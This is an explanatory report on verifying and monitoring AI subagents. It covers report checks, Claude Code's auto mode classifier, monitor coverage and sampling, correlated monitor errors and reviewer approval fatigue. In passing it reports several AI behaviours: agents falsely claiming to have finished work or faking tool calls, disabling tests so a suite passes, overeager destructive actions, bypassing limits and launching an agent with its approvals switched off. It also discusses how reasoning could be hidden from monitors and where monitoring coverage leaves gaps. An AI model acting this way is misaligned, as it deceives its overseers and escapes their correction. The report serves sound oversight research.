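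Agents seldom do this without a prompt. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied more than 2,500 recorded runs of agents working together. They found none in which an agent went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim, though agents did sometimes repeat a calculation. Their 20 types of failure include four in verification:

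- Agents accept a claim without checking it. When one agent wrongly reported that it had no web access, the others stopped trying.
- Agents treat unexamined reports as confirmation. One lead agent wrote "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without opening any of the outlets itself.
- Agents notice a contradiction but don't act on it. A shopping agent saw that a warehouse record showed stock that the merchant claimed not to have, and gave up on the purchase anyway.
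- Agents hold the evidence of a problem but never draw the conclusion. In contract negotiations, agents recorded unsupported counteroffers without inferring that the other side was deceiving them.

These agents worked for different people or companies and kept separate files, and some had opposing interests. An orchestrator usually shares a goal with its subagents, and often a file system, so it has less reason to distrust their reports but can check them more easily. Shekkizhar and colleagues also relied on automated tagging, which could have missed some checks.

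Shekkizhar and colleagues saw verification only where the system required it, for example when a program automatically compared two results. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, agents paid coins to check a partner's answers, but the game offered checking as one of the moves, which may explain why the two findings seem to conflict.

There is less evidence about orchestrators and their own subagents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes a warning that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". The warning comes from Claude Mythos 5, which reviewed a draft of the card at Anthropic's request. It is based on internal reports and preliminary measurements. Anthropic called the review "broadly reasonable" and plans to study subagents in future assessments, but it gave no figure for how often the model relays unverified claims.

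In another test on the same card, Opus 5 analysed datasets that contained planted flaws or that the existing code mishandled, and it identified the problem every time. This is compatible with the other finding because the model can inspect a flawed dataset, but it can't tell whether "I reviewed all the files" is true from the wording alone.

Newer models may overclaim less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to falsely claim that it completed a task, but Anthropic says its automated audit has "relatively thin coverage" of scenarios with several agents. *Section 4a*, an online summary of Anthropic's assessment of the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, cites anecdotal reports from users inside the company who found the model resilient to wrong conclusions from subagents.

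### Finishing the work and getting it right

Before an orchestrator can combine its subagents' results, it has to know that it assigned every part of the job, that every subagent has replied, and that nothing is still running. Agents sometimes fail even at this coordination. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that lead agents routinely submitted their results before other agents had answered them, especially in larger teams.

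Verifying a subagent's report means checking both whether the subagent did what it reports and whether the result is right. A subagent can finish on time after reading only half its files, or read all of them carefully and reach the wrong conclusion. OverclaimBench tests only whether the agent did the reported work, so a report can pass as truthful and still contain a bad review.

*When the Consumer Is an Agent* (Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski, 2026) compared several ways of deciding that a task is complete. Seven models worked with a live data service spread over several sites. One task was to copy a file to another site and confirm that it had arrived, and the other was to delete a file from every site. Each task had a 30-second deadline. The service took time to pass changes between sites, so it could accept a request well before the file had moved.

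The researchers had a separate program check the service every three seconds until the deadline and treated its results as correct. By that standard, 23 of 56 copies and 16 of 56 deletions failed. The table shows how often each of the other methods gave a different result.

| How the system decides | Failed copies accepted (of 23) | Successful copies not accepted (of 33) | Failed deletions accepted (of 16) |
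| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| The agent reports success | 21 | 9 | 12 |
| No request fails and no alarm goes off | 14 | 1 | 11 |
| Another model approves the transcript | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| One look at the service when the agent reports | 1 | 0 | 9 |

In 20 of the 21 false reports that a copy had succeeded, the agent had checked the service at least once. Six times it saw nothing at the destination and still reported success. Other agents took a successfully submitted transfer job as proof that the file had arrived, or read the size of the whole folder instead of the file's size. In five cases the file did arrive, but too late.

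The model that read transcripts accepted no failures, but it also accepted none of the 40 successful deletions. An orchestrator with such a checker would keep redoing finished work. Several of the seven agents used small or old models, so the best current models may make fewer mistakes. But even a better model can't tell from a single early check whether a change will reach every site in time.

### Five ways to check a report

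An orchestrator can start by asking for evidence with each claim. For a file review, the brief could require one line per file, stating how much the subagent read and what it found, with a short quotation and its line number, or the words "not read". This makes it harder for the report to omit gaps and gives later checks specific details to test. In a forty-file review, these lines take up more of the orchestrator's context than a one-sentence report, though the subagent can save them to a file and return only a summary. The main weakness is that the subagent still writes the evidence. It may invent a quotation or offer something real but irrelevant, such as the size of the wrong folder. Agents in OverclaimBench had to explain the scope of their reviews, and most of those whose reviews had gaps still misled the user.

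The next check catches overclaiming directly by comparing these claims with the tool record. A short script can search the saved transcript for files that the subagent claimed to read but never opened. The script should look for the files' contents in the tool results, as Smyth and colleagues did, because a filename in a command doesn't show that any text came back. It should also count the lines read, because in 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agents read less than half of the text.

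This comparison uses almost no model tokens, but a developer has to write the script and keep a reliable log. It can't show whether the subagent understood what it read, and it fails if the subagent can alter the log. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation of OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigation found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts.

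Re-running a sample of the work can catch careless reading and poor judgment as well as skipped files. If a subagent did *m* of its *N* files badly and the orchestrator re-checks *k* of them at random, the probability of picking at least one bad file is

$$P = 1 - \binom{N-m}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}$$

If four of 40 files are bad, a sample of five finds at least one of them 43% of the time, and a sample of ten 70% of the time. If only one file is bad, the figures are 12.5% and 25%. A small sample will therefore often expose a subagent that cut corners throughout, but will usually miss a single serious mistake. Checking a larger sample takes more work. The formula also assumes that the second attempt gets every file right, which may not be true if the same model redoes the work. Some work isn't safe to repeat, such as running a command that sends emails, because the emails would be sent twice.

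When a subagent was supposed to change something, the orchestrator can check for the change itself by running the tests, opening the saved file, or looking for the deleted branch on the server. Orzechowski and colleagues built a gate that accepted a task as complete only after their separate program had detected the required result. Half of the 112 copying tasks ran with a deliberate delay, and many needed more time or another attempt. The gate eventually accepted 109 tasks and listed the other three as unverified. Later observations contradicted none of the 109 acceptances. For the two models whose charges the researchers recorded, the gate raised spending on the model by 5–17%.

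Such a test covers only the condition someone wrote down. Orzechowski and colleagues checked a copied file's size, so a file of the right size with the wrong contents would have passed. Timing also matters, because a single check passed nine of the 16 failed deletions. No direct test can confirm a broad claim such as "this program has no security problems". In a side experiment, giving agents the exact condition and deadline in advance cut failed copies from 23 to 8 out of 56, but the agents still reported six of those eight as complete, so a better brief didn't make their reports trustworthy.

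The check that takes the most compute is to give a new subagent the original question and the files, but not the report. A checker that reads the report first may look only where the report points, like the chess players who kept looking at the squares for a solution they already had. A new subagent can find defects that the first one read but didn't notice. When Smyth and colleagues prepared OverclaimBench, a model that received only the relevant files reported every planted defect, whereas agents with the full folder missed many of them. However, an orchestrator often doesn't know which files to hand over, as the researchers did.

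A full second review takes about as much work as the first and can repeat its mistakes, because copies of one model tend to make the same errors. The second reviewer can also claim to have done more than it did, so the script should examine its tool record too. If the two reviews disagree, the orchestrator should look at the disputed lines itself, since a majority vote could overrule the only agent that noticed the problem.

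Developers probably shouldn't rely on the orchestrator to start these checks itself, because the agents in Shekkizhar and colleagues' study rarely verified anything unprompted. Developers can instead run the script automatically every time a subagent returns, and add the result to the report before the orchestrator reads it.

### An example with 40 files

Suppose an orchestrator has to review a program that transfers money between bank accounts. The program has 40 files averaging 2,000 tokens each, so reading them all once takes about 80,000 tokens. The orchestrator gives ten files to each of four subagents, A, B, C and D. All four report that they have reviewed their files, and together they list three minor problems.

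The orchestrator doesn't know that three of the reviews are faulty:

- B never opened three of its files.
- C opened a 600-line file but read only the first 100 lines.
- D read a file that approves batches of transfers, and described it as checking that the user owns every account. The code checks only the first account in the batch.

The work looks finished because every file has a subagent and every subagent has replied. B's evidence gives a small hint that it may not be, since B quoted exactly from seven files but described the other three only in general terms. But B could easily have made up plausible quotations, and the orchestrator might not notice the difference among 40 entries.

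The script finds B's three unopened files and C's 500 unread lines using very little compute. The orchestrator sends both to a new subagent, which finds a password that someone left in one of the files. Subagents have now read every line, but D's mistake remains because the script finds only unread text, and D did read the file.

Next, the orchestrator re-checks eight randomly chosen files, which takes 16,000 tokens. The chance that D's faulty review is among them is 8 in 40, or 20%. If the sample misses it and turns up nothing new, the orchestrator would be wrong to conclude that the other 32 reviews are sound.

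A direct test can settle D's claim. In a test copy of the program, the orchestrator submits a batch of two transfers as a user who owns the first account but not the second. The program approves both, so the claim is false. A batch with one account would have passed, so whoever writes the test has to think about how the claim could be wrong.

If nobody thinks of that test, a fresh checker might still find the fault. The orchestrator picks the five files that move money, none of which were in the random sample, and gives them to the checker along with the rule that users may transfer money only from their own accounts. The check takes another 10,000 tokens. If the checker reports that the code verifies only the first account, this contradicts D's description, and the orchestrator can open the file to see which is right. But the checker might also describe the familiar, correct version of the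 code, as happened with the faulty proof.

Not counting the reading that B and C should have already done, the sample and the fresh checker add 26,000 tokens, about a third of what the original reading used. That is reasonable for a program that moves money but probably excessive for one that formats a newsletter. In its own report, the orchestrator should tell the user that subagents read all 40 files in full, that 13 of them had a second review, and which claims it tested by running the program. It shouldn't claim that the other 27 files are free of defects, because each has had only one reader.

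## Watching subagents while they run

If a subagent skips three files, the orchestrator can find out afterwards and have another agent read them. Finding out afterwards is much less useful when the subagent has deleted a shared branch or emailed a customer. To prevent that kind of harm, an overseer has to watch the subagent while it works, and decide how much to watch and what to do about a suspicious action.

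### What an overseer can choose to watch

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, describe five ways in which the monitoring of a delegated task can vary.

| Dimension | Lighter option | More intensive option |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Target | Check the final result | Follow the steps, methods and resources used |
| Observability | Infer progress from side effects, such as changed files | Ask for status or receive a stream of events |
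| Transparency | See only what goes in and what comes out | Read the agent's reasoning, decision logic and memory |
| Privacy | The agent reveals all its data | The agent proves cryptographically that its work is correct, without revealing the data |
| Topology | Watch only the agent that received the task directly | Rely on signed statements from that agent about its own subagents |

Whether a monitor checks the result or the steps matters most when an agent can reach a good result by bad means. In the earlier date change example, the test suite passes, so a monitor that checks only the result misses the edit that disabled two tests. A monitor that follows the steps can find it. Tomašev and colleagues recommend following the steps when a task is long or critical, or when the method matters as much as the result.

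Monitoring is harder when subagents have subagents of their own. Suppose agent A delegates to B, and B delegates part of the work to C. A may be unable to see C's work, especially if another company runs C. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that B monitor C and send A a signed summary, so that A only has to monitor how well B monitors. A signature shows who wrote the summary and that nobody has changed it, but not that the summary is true, so Tomašev and colleagues would have a trusted third party certify B's monitoring. Within a single system such as Claude Code, an overseer can avoid the problem by reading the transcripts of every layer.

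The paper offers a framework but no experiments, so it doesn't show how much harm each option would catch. An overseer also has to choose between reading every action and reading a sample, and between blocking a suspicious action and flagging it. Blocking requires a check before the action happens, which slows the agent down, and a false alarm interrupts good work. Flagging doesn't slow the agent down, but deleting a branch takes about a second, and the person who receives the flag may not see it in time.

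### How auto mode checks an action

By default, Claude Code asks the user before it runs commands or changes files. In auto mode, a classifier decides whether to allow or block these actions instead. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic described the system in March 2026. Anthropic built auto mode for people who would otherwise turn off permission prompts, and does not recommend it as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

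Many actions never reach the classifier. The agent can read and search files freely, because doing so changes nothing. It can also edit files inside the project, since version control lets the user inspect and undo the edits. The classifier checks everything else that the user hasn't specifically allowed, including shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project and the launch of subagents. Auto mode suspends some broad permissions that users may have granted, such as permission to run any shell command, because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier.

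The classifier makes its decision in up to two stages:

1. A fast filter answers with a single token, either to block the action or to allow it. Its instructions tell it to err on the side of blocking.
2. If the filter chooses to block, the model reads the same material again, reasons about it, and makes the final decision.

Since most actions pass the first stage, the system seldom has to spend tokens on reasoning.

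At both stages, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own messages or the tool results. Anthropic leaves out the agent's messages so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed. It leaves out tool results because files and web pages can contain an attacker's instructions. A separate probe scans those results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to any that look like an attempt to hijack the agent.

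Anthropic tried other combinations of inputs. The classifier did worse on real incidents when it was also given the agent's messages and the tool results, perhaps because the agent's framing influenced it. With tool calls alone, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. With the inputs Anthropic chose, if an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's name or invented it.

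More than twenty default rules describe what to block, such as destroying data, sending it to outsiders, disabling logs or skipping a review. The classifier judges what a command would do, even if its wording looks harmless. It then judges whether the user authorised that effect. Anything the agent decided for itself counts as unauthorised.

A blocked agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode stops the agent and asks the user what to do. If no user is present, auto mode ends the process.

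### Checks at launch and return

The same classifier checks a subagent's actions, but once the subagent is running, a brief that goes beyond the user's request looks authorised, as in the branch example. In auto mode, the classifier therefore also checks the brief at launch, when it can still compare the brief with the user's own words and stop the subagent from starting.

Auto mode checks again when the subagent finishes, because a subagent with a harmless brief might read a web page that hijacks it partway through. The classifier reviews the subagent's full history of actions before the orchestrator receives the report. If the classifier finds a problem, it only adds a security warning to the report.

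The likely reason is that the subagent has already acted. Throwing away the report would not restore a deleted branch, and the orchestrator would lose its only account of what happened. If the alarm was false, throwing the report away could also waste an hour of good work. A warning seems reasonable, but it leaves the decision to the orchestrator. Shekkizhar and colleagues recorded cases in which agents noticed a problem and did nothing.

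The classifier still checks the orchestrator's later actions, which gives some protection if a hijacked subagent's report leads the orchestrator to attempt something drastic. It gives less protection against a false finding. If a hijacked subagent reports that a program has no security problems, the orchestrator may pass that on to the user without making any tool call that looks suspicious.

### How many dangerous actions get through

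Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The first held 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' sessions. The second held 52 real overeager actions, in which Claude tried to do something dangerous that went beyond what the user had authorised. The third held 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data out.

| | Benign actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data theft attempts missed |
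| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it comes from only 52 actions. About nine were missed, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. That interval accounts only for sampling error. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or it was flagged later, so they exclude any that nobody noticed. If unnoticed actions are also harder for a classifier to recognise, the true miss rate is higher.

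In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user might ask an agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of changes to a program). The agent then tries to overwrite the branch's history, and the classifier treats the request as permission. It could also mistake approval of one action for approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

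The practical effect of these rates depends on how rare dangerous actions are. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. At the measured rates, the classifier would catch about 8 and miss about 2. It would also block 0.4% of the 9,990 harmless actions, or about 40, so only about one in six blocked actions would be dangerous.

| Dangerous actions in 10,000 | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Blocks that are justified |
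| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 40 | 2% |
| 10 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 40 | 17% |
| 100 | 83 | 17 | 40 | 68% |

By the same arithmetic, if 10 actions are dangerous, the first stage alone would catch about 9 of them and block about 850 harmless ones. Adding the second stage avoids roughly 810 of those false alarms but lets about one more dangerous action through. That is probably a good trade for ordinary shell commands, but probably not for a command that could erase a company's live database. For commands like that, an overseer might prefer to rely on the stricter first stage alone. Few commands are that dangerous, so this needn't cause many more interruptions.

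False alarms in auto mode are only mildly disruptive because the agent usually finds another way after one retry. They would be more disruptive if a person had to examine each one.

### Reading the agent's reasoning as well

Auto mode's classifier doesn't use the agent's reasoning, whereas OpenAI has monitored its own agents partly by reading theirs. A monitor that checks only actions can block a harmful command even if the model keeps its bad motive out of its reasoning. But if every command looks ordinary, the motive may show only in the reasoning. Anthropic considers the two approaches complementary.

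However, written reasoning may become less useful to monitors. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two warning signs. One is how well a model can reason without writing anything down, which might let it plan something harmful without leaving a trace. The other is how far a model can control what its written reasoning contains, which might let it leave out incriminating thoughts.

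OpenAI found that models with better pretraining or certain changes in architecture reason better without writing their reasoning down. Reinforcement learning and training on text generated by models can increase models' control over what they write. The measures of these two abilities are imperfect, but OpenAI concludes from them that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. An overseer can still benefit from reading the reasoning, but the blocks on dangerous actions should work without it.

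### Following the whole run

A monitor that judges actions one at a time can also miss harm that results from several actions together. Suppose an agent exports a customer list to a file, compresses the file, gives it a short name and copies it to a public website folder. Only the last step is harmful, and a monitor that sees only that step has no information about what the file contains.

OpenAI had this kind of problem with a model it built to work on its own for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how each step in a series could look acceptable while the series still led to an outcome that nobody would have approved. Earlier models stopped at an obstacle and returned to the user, but this one often kept trying, and it became worse at remembering its instructions as a run went on.

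OpenAI paused internal access to the model, trained it to remember instructions better, and built a monitor that reads the whole run as it develops. If the agent seems to be bypassing a limit, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. This combines flagging with blocking, because the agent can work without approval for each step but can't carry on while the user investigates.

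OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity, though it gave no counts. In one missed case, the model started another coding agent with its approval prompts switched off, although the task didn't require that. In another, it tried to stop every process it could on a machine, and only a timeout prevented damage.

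The second miss shows a problem with rating severity by what happened. The command timed out by luck and might work next time, so anyone testing a monitor should consider what the command would have done. The first miss matters particularly for delegation, because the new agent had fewer limits than the one that started it. An overseer of a tree of subagents therefore has to check each launch.

*How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the layers of OpenAI's internal monitoring as of October: activation probes, which look for patterns in a model's internal activity, followed by a model that reviews the agent's work, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI was sending its more serious cases for human review within 30 minutes, which is quick for an investigation but much too slow to stop a deletion.

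A monitor can only catch problems in the work it reads. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, examined OpenAI's monitoring system from inside the company in July and August. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports their estimate that 99.2% of the traffic from internal Codex agents was eligible for monitoring, but only 75–94% of all agent traffic from OpenAI's strongest models was. When their review began, the monitor did not cover reinforcement learning training runs.

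However good a monitor is, it can't catch harmful actions in work it doesn't cover. In Anthropic's test, auto mode's classifier recognised 83% of harmful actions. A monitor with that rate would catch 82% of all harmful actions if it covered 99.2% of the work, but only 62% if it covered 75%. This assumes harmful actions are equally common in covered and uncovered work. They could be more common in uncovered work, for instance if it consists of unusual set-ups that nobody has connected to the monitor.

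### What a sample can catch

Partial coverage can also be deliberate, since reading everything takes time and computing power. Suppose an overseer reads a randomly chosen share *s* of all actions, and recognises a harmful one with probability *r* when reading it. The overseer then catches any particular harmful action with probability *sr* and misses it with probability 1 − *sr*. If there are *k* harmful actions and the chances are independent, the overseer misses all of them with probability (1 − *sr*)^*k*. The probability of catching at least one is therefore

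$$P = 1 - (1 - sr)^k$$

The table uses *r* = 0.83, again borrowed from auto mode.

| Share of actions read | 1 harmful action | 10 harmful actions | 30 harmful actions |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 1% | 0.8% | 8% | 22% |
| 10% | 8% | 58% | 93% |
| 50% | 42% | 99.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 100% | 83% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

An overseer who reads one action in ten will probably discover that an agent keeps doing something harmful, but will almost certainly miss a harmful action that happens only once. This overseer has a 0.083 chance of catching each harmful action, so the first one caught is, on average, about the twelfth. That may be acceptable if the agent is leaving misleading comments in a program, but not if it is deleting other people's work.

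The formula can also overestimate the chance of catching harmful actions. An overseer will often find it easier to read one in ten transcripts in full than one in ten actions across all of them. But if all ten harmful actions are in a single transcript, reading whole transcripts lowers the chance of catching any of them from 58% to about 10%, the chance of picking that transcript. Reading scattered actions avoids this but makes it hard to see where a sequence is leading. A quick check of every action, combined with a full reading of some randomly chosen transcripts, would partly address both problems.

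The formula also assumes an overseer that misses one harmful action could still recognise the next one like it. If the overseer cannot recognise a certain kind of action, it will miss every example, however much it reads.

Auto mode selects actions to check by type rather than at random, which makes sense because a shell command can do more damage than a file search. But the agent that disabled two tests did so by editing a file inside the project, and auto mode allows such edits without running the classifier. Checking a random sample of the allowed actions gives an overseer some chance of finding harm that the selection rules miss.

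### Which actions need a gate

A gate is a check that an action has to pass before it happens. Suppose a share *p* of actions is dangerous, and a gate misses a share *m* of those and wrongly blocks a share *f* of the harmless ones. Let *H* be the harm from a dangerous action and *C* the cost of a false block. Leaving aside the cost of running it, the gate is worth having if

$$p(1 - m)H > (1 - p)fC$$

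With 10 dangerous actions in 10,000 and auto mode's error rates, this holds whenever *H* is more than about five times *C*. A false block usually leads to one retry, so the gate would be worthwhile even for modest harms.

However, *H* should include only the harm that would remain after somebody flagged the action and tried to undo it. A bad edit under version control does little lasting harm if somebody finds it before the program ships, but an email to a customer does all its harm at once. Tomašev and colleagues treat failures similarly. An orchestrator can automatically reassign a failed task if its effects are reversible, but a failure in a critical, irreversible task should stop the work or go to a person.

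On this reasoning, the following actions need a gate:

- deleting or overwriting something that has no backup
- sending messages, money or private data to outsiders
- changing live systems, or resources that other people use
- changing permissions, logs or the monitor itself
- starting a subagent, or a scheduled job that will outlast the session

Although actions of the last two types are often easy to reverse, they weaken later checks. For example, a person can stop a subagent in a second, but until then a bad brief makes everything the subagent does look authorised. Other actions can usually go ahead while a monitor follows the run and an overseer reads a sample.

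These gates resemble the checks people need at what Norman called critical choice points, such as the junction on the drive home. The handoff is a similar point in delegated work, because a vague request can turn into any of several precise orders there. In the Welsh bus crash, the low bridge was the driver's last chance to remember what he was driving, and a gate before an irreversible step is likewise the last chance to catch a mistake.

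Software can run a gate every time, so a gate, unlike the driver, doesn't depend on the agent's attention. But it still needs the right information. When auto mode's classifier mistakes a vague request for consent, it checks at the right moment but gets the answer wrong, much as people do in Botvinick and Plaut's account when their record of the task is corrupted. A clear record of what the user has approved, available at each existing gate, might therefore help more than adding gates.

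### When the monitor shares the agent's mistakes

A monitor may also be wrong because it runs on the same model as the agent, or a closely related one. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents built on the same model started work on a game at the same time, and 18 chose the same branch name. In another, each agent could build anything impressive, and over half built either a ray tracer, which draws realistic images, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could communicate.

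Anthropic points out that agents differ only in their context, the software around them and the underlying model. When these are similar, if one agent makes a bad decision, many others are likely to make it too. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that failures can spread through a system whose agents are too similar.

Neither source measures how often a monitor shares an agent's mistakes. If an agent interprets a request to clean up a pull request as permission to rewrite its history, a monitor built on the same model may do the same. This could explain some of auto mode's misses, but a different model or a hurried person might also interpret the request that way.

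Shared errors also reduce the value of a second monitor. Suppose two monitors each miss 17% of dangerous actions, and the second misses a share *q* of the ones the first misses. Then a share 0.17*q* of all dangerous actions will get past both monitors.

| Share of the first monitor's misses that the second also misses | Dangerous actions that pass both |
| :- | :- |
| 17% (independent errors) | 3% |
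| 50% | 8.5% |
| 100% (identical errors) | 17% |

A developer can estimate *q* by running both monitors on the same set of known dangerous actions. This is more informative than comparing their miss rates, because two monitors with the same miss rate may miss the same actions or different ones.

Developers can also use Anthropic's list of what distinguishes agents to make a monitor more independent. Auto mode already gives its classifier different instructions from the agent's and a different context, which leaves out the agent's explanations. A developer could go further and use another company's model. An older or smaller model would also add some variety, but it may be too weak to understand what a stronger agent is doing. Even a model that misses 40% of dangerous actions on its own can be a useful second monitor if it catches many that the first one misses.

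### When corrections hide a worsening subagent

Good monitoring can create a problem of its own by making a subagent look better than it is. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this masking. Suppose a subagent gets a share *σ* of its work right before anyone corrects it, and a reviewer finds and fixes a share *c* of its errors. The share of finished work that is right is then

$$\sigma_{\text{corr}} = \sigma + (1 - \sigma)c$$

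In Azevedo's example, the subagent gets 66.7% of its work right and the reviewer fixes 70% of the errors, so 90% of the finished work is right. Dividing 90 by 66.7 gives a masking index of 1.35, so the subagent appears 35% more competent than it is. An orchestrator that sees only finished work might give the subagent harder tasks or drop the reviewer. Dropping the reviewer would raise the error rate from 10% to 33%.

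Masking also makes a decline hard to notice. According to the formula, when the subagent's accuracy falls, the accuracy of the finished work falls by only 1 − *c* times as much. With a reviewer who fixes 70% of errors, a fall from 80% to 60% in the subagent's accuracy lowers the accuracy of the finished work from 94% to 88%. If the reviewer responds by working harder and fixes 85% of errors, the accuracy of the finished work stays at 94% and doesn't reveal the decline.

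At some point the reviewer can't keep up. If the reviewer has time to check only a share *K/N* of the work, then keeping the finished work at a target accuracy *p* requires

$$\frac{K}{N} \ge \frac{p - \sigma}{(1 - \sigma)c}$$

Azevedo calculates that if a subagent is right 55% of the time and a reviewer fixes 65% of the errors in the work they check, the reviewer has to check at least 85% of the work for the finished work to be 80% right. Even checking everything would make it at most 84% right, so a target of 85% accuracy would be out of reach. The model is simple and treats all errors as equally bad, so its average is a poor guide for an overseer who cares about rare disasters.

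Auto mode could cause masking too. A subagent might try to delete a batch of shared branches, be blocked, and then list the branches for the user to approve instead. Its report would describe sensible work, and the blocked attempt would appear only in the transcript. After twenty such reports, the orchestrator may conclude that this kind of subagent is careful.

Azevedo proposes deciding how much to trust an agent from its uncorrected work. For Claude Code, a developer could track how often the classifier blocks each kind of subagent per thousand actions. A rise would be a warning even if every finished task looked fine. But it might also mean that the tasks had become harder or the classifier stricter. The developer would therefore need to repeat a fixed set of test tasks, in a copy of the system where mistakes do no harm, and score the subagent's uncorrected first attempts.

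## Keeping human reviewers from approving out of habit

When a gate can't determine whether an action is safe, a person usually has to allow or refuse it. After enough harmless requests, that person may start approving them without looking. Agent developers call this approval fatigue. It is a form of automation complacency, which psychologists were studying in pilots decades before coding agents existed.

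### A test with 1,053 reviewers

The largest experiment on this comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in a coding environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran.

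The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate didn't change with session length.

With this many testers, sampling error is small (the 95% interval for the 13.6% runs from about 11.5% to 15.7%). The set-up is a bigger source of doubt, because Anthropic sells Claude Code and gains when customers let it run for longer, so it had a reason to want this result. Even an honest company in that position might test commands that its classifier handles well. That makes the classifier's 89% more doubtful than the 13.6%, and an earlier version caught only 83% of real overeager actions. But the choice of commands would have to be extremely biased to produce a gap of 75 percentage points.

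The testers also weren't working on their own code. They had nothing to lose and may not have known which files mattered, so the study probably underestimates how often a developer would protect a live database. But knowing they were being evaluated could have raised their score, and so could the choice of a clearly dangerous command, since an agent's real mistakes are often subtle.

Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. A tester who refused every command would catch all the dangerous ones, so without that figure we can't tell how much of the gap comes from poor judgment rather than a general willingness to approve.

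Tiredness can't explain the whole result, because testers approved 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. The later fall accounts for at most 12 points. Unless the experimenters chose the moment of the swap at random, some of that fall may also come from who was being tested, since people who click quickly get through more prompts. The testers may have brought the habit from earlier work, or a command on a single line may not have given them enough information.

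Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of the manually approved sessions as containing seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work, so this evidence is weaker than the experiment's, though it supports the same conclusion.

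Many users turn off permission prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had allowed actions without prompts. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do. For example, approving "python3 setup.py" means approving whatever that script contains.

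### Why users reject more plans than commands

Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely. That may be true, but there are at least three other explanations.

Most commands are harmless, so a 3% rejection rate could be about right. Users may also reject a plan because they want something different, not because it is dangerous, and changing a plan before work starts costs them little. Finally, a plan contains many decisions. If a user objects to each step with probability 0.03, and the objections are independent, the probability of objecting to at least one of *n* steps is

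$$1 - 0.97^n$$

A user who paid no more attention to each step of a plan than to each command would still reject 39% of plans with about 16 steps.

An experimenter could separate these explanations by putting the same dangerous step in a plan for some users and in a permission prompt for others, then counting how often each group objects to it. Until somebody does this, the 39% shows that users are willing to reject plans, but not that they are good at finding danger in them.

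### Habits that form over months

Reviewers may also become more lenient over a longer period. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests written by coding agents in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on the code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of a reviewer's experience to 0.79 in the last tenth.

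Yu and colleagues consider three explanations: reviewers had learned that the agents deserved more trust, they had too much work, or they had got into the habit of approving. They favour habit, because reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. But better agents could produce the same pattern, because good code gives a reviewer less to comment on. Approval of human-written code fell in the same repositories, which rules out general leniency but not an improvement in the agents. The dataset has no measure of code quality, so it can't show whether habit or better agents explain the rise in approvals.

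In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that controlled the quality of the code. They gave 36 people six Python tasks each and a coding agent to write the code. Two of the agent's solutions were correct, two failed the supplied checks, and two had a silent defect, which passed the checks but broke a requirement. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

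People left 43 of 71 silent defects unfixed in the work they handed in, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the defect and 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it, though some of the extra time would have gone into making the repair.

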